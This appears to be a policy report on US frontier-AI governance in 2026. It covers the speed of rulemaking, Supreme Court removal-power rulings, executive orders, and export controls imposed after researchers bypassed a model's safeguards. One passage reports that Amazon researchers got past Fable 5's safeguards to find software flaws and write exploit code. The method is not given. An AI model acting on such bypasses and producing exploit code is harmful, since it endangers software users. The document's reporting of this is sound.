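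**Emergency orders** are the fastest tool, provided Congress has already granted the power. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day. Courts can quickly block an order that goes beyond the statute. In November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency used an emergency power to make large employers require Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked the requirement ten weeks later, finding that Congress had given the agency power over workplace dangers, not public health in general.

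Congress has also let officials act quickly and complete the fuller procedure afterward. Chemists can alter an illegal drug faster than officials can ban the new version, so the Attorney General may ban a substance temporarily, after 30 days' notice, if it poses an imminent hazard. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third while officials decide whether to make it permanent. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991. A similar law for AI could let a regulator restrict a dangerous capability at once but require the regulator to hear objections before making the restriction permanent.

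An agency can revise guidance in days, and courts may give it some weight if it is persuasive. But if the agency treats the guidance as binding, a court can strike it down as a rule that skipped the required procedure.

A statute or rule can set a threshold for regulation and let the agency change it. Some current rules base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this measure may become less useful, because developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers. A regulator that could change the measure through a short procedure would not have to enforce an outdated one for years. But it could also use that power to exempt a favoured company, so Congress would need to limit how far the threshold could move and require the agency to publish its reasons.

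Congress went further for baby products in the *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* (2008), which required the CPSC to use notice and comment to make voluntary safety standards binding or write stricter ones. Under a 2011 amendment, when the organisation behind a voluntary standard revises it, the new version normally becomes binding after 180 days unless the CPSC rejects it within 90. This keeps the rules current without a new rulemaking each time, but it gives the private organisation considerable influence over them.

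### What a change of structure could save

The evidence supports a rough estimate for a rulemaking that would otherwise take 18 months.

| Change | Basis for the estimate | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| One head instead of a commission | A seventh of the time spent on the NRC's Part 53 | Up to 2.6 months |
| No formal White House review | 5.8% of the total, from Legal Planet | About 1 month |
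| A deadline from Congress | About 100 days, from the Congressional Research Service | About 3 months |
| One more kind of specialist on the drafting team | Over 30% of the total, from Carrigan and Mills | Over 5 months |

Suppose a government wants the rule in six months and must cut 12 months from the process. Replacing a commission with a single head would save about a fifth of that time, and also removing White House review would bring the total to 30%. These estimates are generous, because the figure for a single head comes from one unusually long rulemaking, and the SEC's median of eight months suggests that a commission need not be slow. The two savings are also hard to combine, because single-headed agencies have usually had to go through White House review, while Presidents long exempted independent commissions from it.

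A bad structure can add far more delay than a good one removes. The FEC went 19 months without a quorum, and the FCC's Democrats waited 32 months for a majority. Neither agency could have issued a contested rule during those periods, even with a strict deadline or a well-organised drafting team. Structure also matters more for emergency orders because they have no comment period. If staff can assess a dangerous model in a day but the agency needs a week to assemble a quorum, most of the delay comes from the quorum requirement.

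## What is left of agency independence after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling?

Congress made some agencies independent partly so that their rules would last. If a government can reverse a policy whenever it likes, people will hesitate to rely on it, so the government may do better to give the decision to officials it can't easily overrule. Economists and political scientists call this credible commitment.

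An early American example appears in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling about the Federal Reserve. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Congress responded by creating the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private shareholders rather than politicians. Alexander Hamilton later wanted private directors for the First Bank of the United States too, so that they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

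The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to comply early with a rule. Suppose a rule requires an AI developer to build security that costs $60 million. If the developer waits and the rule survives, it pays $100 million for fines and rushed work. If it waits and a new government repeals the rule, it pays nothing. Building now makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the rule has more than a 60% chance of surviving. A regulator that raises that chance from 50% to 70% gets the security built without changing the rule or the fine.

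Commitment protects bad rules as well as good ones. A government might sensibly commit itself to having someone test frontier models, but not to a particular test that will be out of date within a year.

Critics also object that insulating officials from the President takes decisions away from voters. If people elect a President who promised to change AI policy, they can reasonably complain when the last President's appointees block the change. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) added that officials whom the President can't fire aren't free of politics, since they often defer to Congress instead.

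Independence has also produced less stability than it should in theory. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, pointed out that the FTC's priorities changed between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, even though its members were protected from removal. She was arguing that independent agencies still respond to elections. If they do, companies could not count on the FTC to keep the same priorities, just as internet providers could not count on the FCC to keep the same policy on net neutrality.

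Congress makes agencies independent for political reasons as well as to keep policy stable. David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency from the President when the other party held the White House. According to Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, the Federal Reserve's structure came more from compromises needed to pass the bill that created it than from any wish to copy Hamilton's bank.

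Independence also made Congress more willing to give agencies power. In 1938 James Landis, a leading theorist of New Deal regulation, noted that broad powers and independent agencies tended to go together. Legislators drafting an AI bill today may also worry about giving a President broad powers, but they can no longer ease that worry by protecting the regulator's leaders from dismissal.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

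The Constitution describes how the President appoints senior officials, but the only removal process it describes is impeachment. The Supreme Court has developed the other rules on removal case by case.

| Year | Case | Official | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | *Myers* | Postmaster | Congress can't make the President get the Senate's consent to a dismissal |
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | FTC commissioner | Congress can limit the President's reasons for dismissal |
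| 1988 | *Morrison* | Independent counsel investigating senior officials | Congress can protect some lower-ranking officers |
| 2010 | *Free Enterprise Fund* | Member of an audit board under the SEC | Congress can't add a second layer of protection beneath protected commissioners |
| 2020 | *Seila Law* | CFPB director | Congress can't protect an agency's sole head |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | FTC commissioner | Congress can't protect FTC commissioners either |
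| 2026 | *Cook* | Federal Reserve governor | Congress can protect Federal Reserve governors |

The 1935 case began when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that the commission mostly helped Congress and the courts and did not use the President's executive power.

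For decades Congress relied on this decision to create independent commissions. Even in *Seila Law*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the CFPB's constitutional problem by turning it into a commission, but his 2026 opinion for the Court ruled out that solution.

President Trump began taking control of independent agencies well before the Court ruled. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA's review of draft rules to many of them. The order also required their staff to follow the President's and Attorney General's interpretations of the law. The President can enforce such an order much more easily if he can fire a chair who ignores it.

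In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said they were out of step with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The commission had two members from each party at the time, and Trump would have had a majority once the Senate confirmed his pending nominee for the fifth seat. The firings gave him control sooner and removed the only members likely to dissent.

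Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. Bedoya withdrew from the lawsuit to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The final ruling came on 29 June 2026, 15 months after the firings.

### What the Court decided and what it left open

The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who can't carry out every law alone. In his view, officials who help are using the President's power, so the President must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise voters can't fairly hold the President responsible for what those officials do. He also argued that the First Congress had settled the question in 1789, when it created the first departments and recognised the President's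 power to remove their heads.

The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them and sues for penalties. In the ruling, Roberts called all of these powers executive. An AI regulator that could require safety tests, suspend models and fine developers would have the same kinds of power, so the President could almost certainly fire its leaders at will.

Sotomayor replied that no clause in the Constitution gives the President unlimited power to remove officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had built the modern government on the understanding that this power could be limited. She accepted that officials should answer to the President but argued that stability and impartiality matter too. In her view, elected politicians should decide how to balance these aims for each agency.

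Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its effects. Congress has let agencies write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, and a President who controls all the agencies can use those powers together. A company that survives an investigation by one agency might then face a hostile rule from another. Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because the President could veto a bill to do so and an override would need a two-thirds majority in each house.

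Gorsuch wants courts to respond by limiting how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. No other justice joined his opinion, but it gives Congress another reason to define an AI regulator's powers precisely.

The Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. It also didn't rule on lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants, although the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the decision invites arguments that the President can remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil-service protections.

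Partisan-balance requirements also remain in statute because the Court didn't rule on them. They restrict appointments rather than dismissals. In *Myers* the Court accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office if they leave the President a real choice. A future President could still challenge the requirements by citing Roberts's statement that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work".

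A President may not need to bring that challenge, because the President can now fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve Board while she fought her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

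The Supreme Court held that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation kept largely free of presidential control. The Court also stressed the danger of political interference in monetary policy, which influences interest rates and the supply of money. Even a suspicion of interference can do damage, because people who expect the President to push for low interest rates before an election may also expect higher inflation and raise prices in advance.

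The President can still remove Cook if he gives her notice of the charges and a chance to answer, and if the cause is substantial. The Court didn't decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removal, and it left Trump free to try again. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that he promised to act "immediately". Presidents also influence the Federal Reserve by choosing its governors, with the Senate's consent.

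An AI regulator would be very unlikely to qualify for the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need a precedent from the founding era, and there is no obvious one for testing computer models. The regulator's lawyers could argue that AI safety, like monetary policy, suffers when politicians pursue short-term gains. But the Court relied on history as well as on that danger, and the same argument would cover nuclear safety and many other fields.

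Congress probably couldn't keep AI regulation independent by assigning it to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the Supreme Court warned that it wasn't approving new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, doubted that history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether there might be other exceptions. An AI bill that depends on another exception would be legally risky until the Court answers that question.

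A body that only helps Congress has a better chance of staying independent. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress could set up an office to evaluate AI models and report to legislators, much as GAO audits government programmes. A separate regulator under the President would then decide how to act on the results.

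Such an office would be weak if developers refused to cooperate. Forcing them to hand over models might count as executing the law against private companies, which is the President's job under *Slaughter*. The office could rely on voluntary access or ask a congressional committee to issue a subpoena, but neither would guarantee quick testing. Sotomayor expects the President to gain control of the Chemical Safety Board, which mainly investigates accidents, so an investigative role may not be enough to protect a body outside Congress from presidential control.

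### What happened to commissions that lost members

The FTC kept working after the firings, because its internal rules defined a quorum as a majority of the members in office. It still had only two commissioners when the Court ruled, and the President had appointed no Democrats to replace the two he fired.

Other bodies stopped making decisions. In January 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which judges disputes between employers and unions. That left the board with two members, one short of its quorum, and it couldn't decide cases for most of the year.

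Ten days after *Slaughter*, Trump removed the remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission, which gives federal grants to states, oversees the testing of voting machines and maintains the national voter registration form. The commission had resisted his efforts to make people document their citizenship before registering, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Donald Trump ousts election commission members in latest push* (2026). NPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) quotes a White House official who cited *Slaughter* as authority for the dismissals.

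*Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reported that the commission's three remaining members were all fired or resigned. The law professor Jonathan Turley titled his article about it *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (Turley, 2026). The commission normally has four members, two from each party, and needs three votes to act. Staff can continue routine work, but nobody is left to vote on a disputed change.

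These cases show that a quorum rule affects what a President gains by firing commissioners. With a low quorum, the President can remove opponents and let allies carry on. With a high quorum, firing opponents may leave the commission unable to act, so a President who wants new rules has a reason to keep those opponents, though a President who would prefer no AI regulation does not.

### The insulation that remains

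Fixed terms have lost most of their value. In *Cook* the Court explained that, without protection from removal, a fixed term only limits how long an official can serve. To replace inherited members early, a new President must still fire them openly, which is politically damaging, though that didn't deter Trump.

Congress can also require nominees to have relevant qualifications, such as experience in computer security, and the Senate can reject those who lack them. But a President can nominate a loyalist who barely qualifies or, in a single-administrator agency, leave the post to an acting head. Congress could set qualifications for acting heads too, though more requirements would make vacancies harder to fill.

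Protected funding is a poor defence against an agency's own leader, as the CFPB's experience showed. A statute could make payments to an AI regulator automatic, but a hostile head might still leave the money unspent, and the White House budget office controls when most agencies can spend their funds.

Mandatory duties are harder to avoid because people can sometimes enforce them in court. But courts are much less willing to order an agency to punish a particular company. The Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. A President could therefore leave a testing rule in force but tell the regulator to ignore violations. Congress could reduce this risk by putting duties directly on developers and letting injured people sue them.

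Career staff can preserve expertise and record what they find, and the law generally protects them from arbitrary dismissal. But some policy-related posts lack this protection, and Presidents can try to move more jobs into that category. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that did so for "tens of thousands" of positions, including some at independent agencies. An engineer who helps decide which AI capabilities are dangerous might well fall into the category. A President can also drive people out without firing them, and AI evaluators can often earn more in industry.

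A duty to publish findings, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone keeping their job. Once a regulator has published evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks, a new head can't make that evidence secret again. But before publication, a President could have the regulator run fewer tests, ask narrower questions or withhold results on security grounds. Congress could require a minimum set of tests and have staff send the full results to its committees and the agency's head at the same time. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full description of a dangerous capability could help criminals.

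Court review protects rules against a hasty repeal. An agency must explain why it has changed its mind, and a judge can restore a rule if the explanation is poor. But the person suing must usually show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the rule guards against a disaster that hasn't happened. A President can also avoid the repeal process by having the agency not enforce the rule, as happened with the CFPB's limits on payday lenders' withdrawals.

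The Congressional Research Service describes other options that *Slaughter* seems to leave open, including statutory quorums and supermajority votes. If a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act and has three members from the President's party, those three need at least one vote from the other party. Firing both minority members wouldn't let them act alone, because three members can't cast four votes.

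Requiring four votes for every decision would recreate the deadlock that has troubled the FEC. Congress could instead let three members adopt or strengthen a rule but require four to weaken it. That would make the rule more durable without slowing its adoption. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, so the law might let three members replace an outdated test with one at least as demanding. Members would disagree about whether a new test met that standard, and courts might have to decide.

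Even under this arrangement, the President could find a friendly member of the other party to fill the fourth seat, although the Senate could refuse to confirm them. Non-enforcement would also still be possible. These measures can make the President's interference slower and more visible, which helps most when Congress, the courts or voters are willing to respond, but they cannot make a regulator act against a President determined to stop it. A private industry board might be more independent of the President but would raise separate problems of capture and legal authority.

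### Does the number of heads still matter?

Congress could once get more policy continuity from a commission than from a single administrator because the President couldn't fire the commission's members, though the commission might be slower. After *Slaughter*, the President can replace five commissioners as freely as one administrator, subject to the Senate's consent to the replacements. Commissions have therefore lost much of that continuity but still have most of the delay.

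Commissions still differ from agencies with one head in some ways. A commission votes in public on major rules, and its minority members can dissent unless the President removes them. The Senate has more nominees to question and more chances to bargain. Congress can require a cross-party vote to weaken a commission's rule, which it can't do at an agency with one head. A disadvantage is that vacancies can still stop a commission from acting, while they rarely stop an agency with one head.

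These differences will matter more under some Presidents than others. A President who values stability for AI companies might keep opposition members and accept their dissents, while the next might fire them in the first week. Congress can't know who will be President in ten years, so it would be unwise to rely on a commission's membership to protect important safety rules. Duties and default requirements written into the statute are more reliable because no President can repeal them alone.

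The choice between a commission and an administrator is therefore now mostly about speed, deliberation and access to information, and much less about independence. If Congress still prefers a commission, it could make the minority members more useful by giving them their own technical staff and access to test results, though they may not be in office long enough to make much use of either.

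## Can the White House govern AI directly without a regulator?

A President can act on frontier AI without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. Departments under presidential control already have powers over exports, government contracts and computer security, and after *Slaughter* the President can direct most formerly independent agencies too. But an executive order can't create new legal powers. The President can use it to direct how officials use the powers Congress has given them, so a President who wants to make every developer test its models still needs a statute that allows it.

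From June 2026, the Trump administration governed frontier AI directly, without a regulator, through two executive orders, a letter to one company, a request to another, an accord with the industry and a task force.

### An order, a letter and a request

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Officials had been arguing over how restrictive to make the testing programme and whether to make it mandatory.

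The White House settled on a voluntary framework. The order gave several departments until 1 August to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

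Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the department sent the company a letter barring any foreign national from using either version without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered even its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

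The two sides disagree about why this happened. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that every other model it tested could produce the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

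The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about serious ways around their safeguards, and computing power for its tests.

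Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, the Miami Herald reported. He added that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. After testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, two weeks after the request became public.

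### An accord and a task force

*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September, makes "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. The order gives the President's science adviser until 28 November to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A White House definition can guide officials, but it can't change what a statute means.

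The more important document that day was a separate accord with AI companies, which their chief executives signed after a White House summit. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Trump has called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibilities. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the Vice President, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among its members. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive. Ferguson's role in running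 a White House project shows how far the FTC has moved from the independence Congress intended.

The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. The Force asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and control of and accountability for AI models. Michael is building a system through which companies will report hacks, failed safeguards and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but attendees didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

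According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Force had gone further by early December and told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That gave them about four weeks, roughly the time an agency typically allows just for comments on a draft rule.

The White House acted fastest when it wanted to stop a single product. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the episode was over within three weeks. By comparison, the FCC took 18 days just to confirm that an old law covered cloned voices, and the FEC spent 16 months on deepfakes. The White House has been slower to make general policy. The Force's 120 days are slightly longer than METR's latest doubling time for AI ability, and six months after the June order the administration was still relying mainly on requests and promises.

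### What happens to a company that refuses

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary government access before release | President's power to direct departments | None in the order |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act, on a disputed reading | Fines or prosecution |
| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None needed for a request | No direct penalty, but a risk of export controls |
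| 29 September | New official term for AI | President's power to direct departments | Does not apply to companies |
| 29 September | Industry accord | Companies' consent | No direct penalty |
| 31 December | Deadline to hire safety auditors | No federal statute requires it | Unclear |

Only the June letter had legal force. Commerce's export bureau can send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

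OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its own market, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would harm the company. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order's voluntary process.

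The audit deadline is harder to assess because Congress has never required such audits. The administration could favour compliant companies when it awards contracts, or threaten the others with export controls. If a company publicly promised to hire an auditor and didn't, the FTC might also sue it for deceiving customers, but the FTC would have no such claim against a company that had promised nothing.

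### Does the government already approve releases?

One of the bills before Congress would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in June by their outlet, Transformer, similarly concluded that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime".

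When reporters described GPT-5.6 as having a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said the timing of releases is entirely up to the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the official cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing.

The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or approval requirement. It doesn't forbid Commerce from imposing one under another law, and a later section preserves departments' existing powers. The 12 June letter therefore didn't break the order, although it required the kind of permission that the order didn't itself create.

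Other evidence supports Transformer's account. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 to US organisations.

However, this evidence comes from two companies over about a month. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing permission, and no published rule requires developers to wait for an answer. "Approval in effect" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but the system as a whole looks more like an informal veto that officials may or may not use. That can be worse for a developer than a licence, because a licence usually gives some assurance that the product can stay on sale, while a company that gets an informal go-ahead could still receive a letter the following week.

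### Five tests of legitimacy

Companies and the public need good reasons besides speed to accept a decision. They can ask whether a statute authorised it, whether they had a say, whether officials explained it and treated similar companies alike, and whether a court could review it.

The President can plainly ask companies for voluntary access or tell officials what to call AI, but the statutory authority for the export controls is much more doubtful. Export law covers "technology" as well as goods, and it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This fits model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Fable 5's users sent questions and got answers without ever receiving the weights.

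Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of technology. Commerce explained in its 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although one regulation it cited covers only military-intelligence uses in certain countries.

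Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another argument, that some answers, such as help with building cyberattack tools, might themselves count as controlled technology. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to Commerce.

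The public had almost no say in any of these measures. Officials negotiated with developers, while customers, outside researchers and the foreign employees who lost access had no formal way to comment. Skipping public comment is defensible for an emergency order, but not for the voluntary framework or the audit deadline, where officials had weeks or months to consult. They could also have restricted Fable 5 first and invited comments afterwards, as the law allows for temporary drug bans.

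The government also gave little explanation for its decision. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". But the bureau had not done the analysis itself, and he referred legislators to CAISI. Officials had good reason to keep the technique secret, but they could still have published the general nature of the threat and what a developer must do to end the restriction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recommends.

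Without published reasons, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the government treated companies equally. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if advanced hacking ability justified the controls, other developers should have received letters too. By contrast, the order grounding the Boeing 737 Max 9 applied no matter which airline owned the aircraft. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, he strengthened suspicions that the administration was punishing the company.

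The OpenAI request is some evidence against that suspicion. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, so they seem to have applied a roughly similar standard to a company they weren't fighting. But they made a private request to OpenAI and issued a legal order to Anthropic, perhaps because OpenAI cooperated from the start and Anthropic, by the government's account, didn't. Rewarding cooperation is normal in law enforcement, but companies need to know beforehand what counts as cooperating.

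Courts could in principle review the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The act exempts export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

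Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Judges usually don't rule on a dispute that is over, though they sometimes do when the government could easily repeat what it did. Requests are even harder to challenge because there is no order for a judge to strike down, and the June executive order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Developers may also avoid suing officials whose goodwill they will need for the next release. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the letter but complied and negotiated.

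The voluntary measures do fairly well on legal authority, at least on paper, but all the measures do badly on participation. The export controls also have serious problems with legal authority, reason-giving and equal treatment. An agency can fail these tests too, but ordinary rulemaking makes that harder.

### Would deals work better than rules?

The administration presents its cooperation with AI companies as a deliberate choice. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with these companies instead of regulating them. The Treasury has backed a plan for an industry body. In the June order, the administration argues that heavy regulation would hold back innovation and that the government needs the best technology quickly to defend its own systems. Kessler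 told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

There is a serious argument for governing AI directly from the White House. Developers know their models best, and they will probably share more with officials who are helping them than with officials looking for violations. An agreement can also address a problem that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. The government got a stronger filter on Fable 5 and a promise of earlier testing from Anthropic in under three weeks, while an agency starting an 18-month rulemaking in June 2026 would not finish until December 2027. The administration's supporters can also fairly say that a temporary loss of access is worth accepting if it prevents a major cyberattack.

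But the Anthropic agreement is weak evidence for voluntary cooperation, because Anthropic made its promises while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market. Export controls gave officials a great deal of bargaining power, and developers might not make the same promises without a threat, or keep them once officials turn to something else.

Critics object most to the unpredictability. Transformer called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because the government acted after the launch, without an agreed threshold for danger. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks both a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. A regulator with a wider range of powers might have kept the model available while ordering Anthropic to fix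 the filter within a few days, or to block hacking-related requests until it did.

Members of Congress from both parties have raised related concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, also warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

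The shutdown also affected customers abroad. The loss of trust will be hard to repair even though Commerce reversed its decision, according to an article in Lawfare. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a new model as free from "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to use open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. A shift to open-weight models could make later emergencies harder to manage. The government was able to remove Fable 5 from the market with one letter because Anthropic ran it centrally, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of customers have downloaded.

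Presidents can also easily undo each other's work. President Biden's October 2023 order made developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, and 13 months later it was using export law to control access to a model. A future President could cancel the June 2026 order just as quickly, without a draft, a comment period or a vote.

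## Which designs resist capture, and would an industry-funded body work?

When the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to provide computing power for official tests of its models. This should help the testers, but it also makes them depend on a company they have to judge. Such dependence is a common route to capture, and a government can't avoid it just by choosing a commission or a single administrator to run the agency.

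### How industries win over their regulators

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually shape regulation for their own benefit, largely because each company has far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions opposing it, while few people would take an afternoon to defend a rule worth $10 to them.

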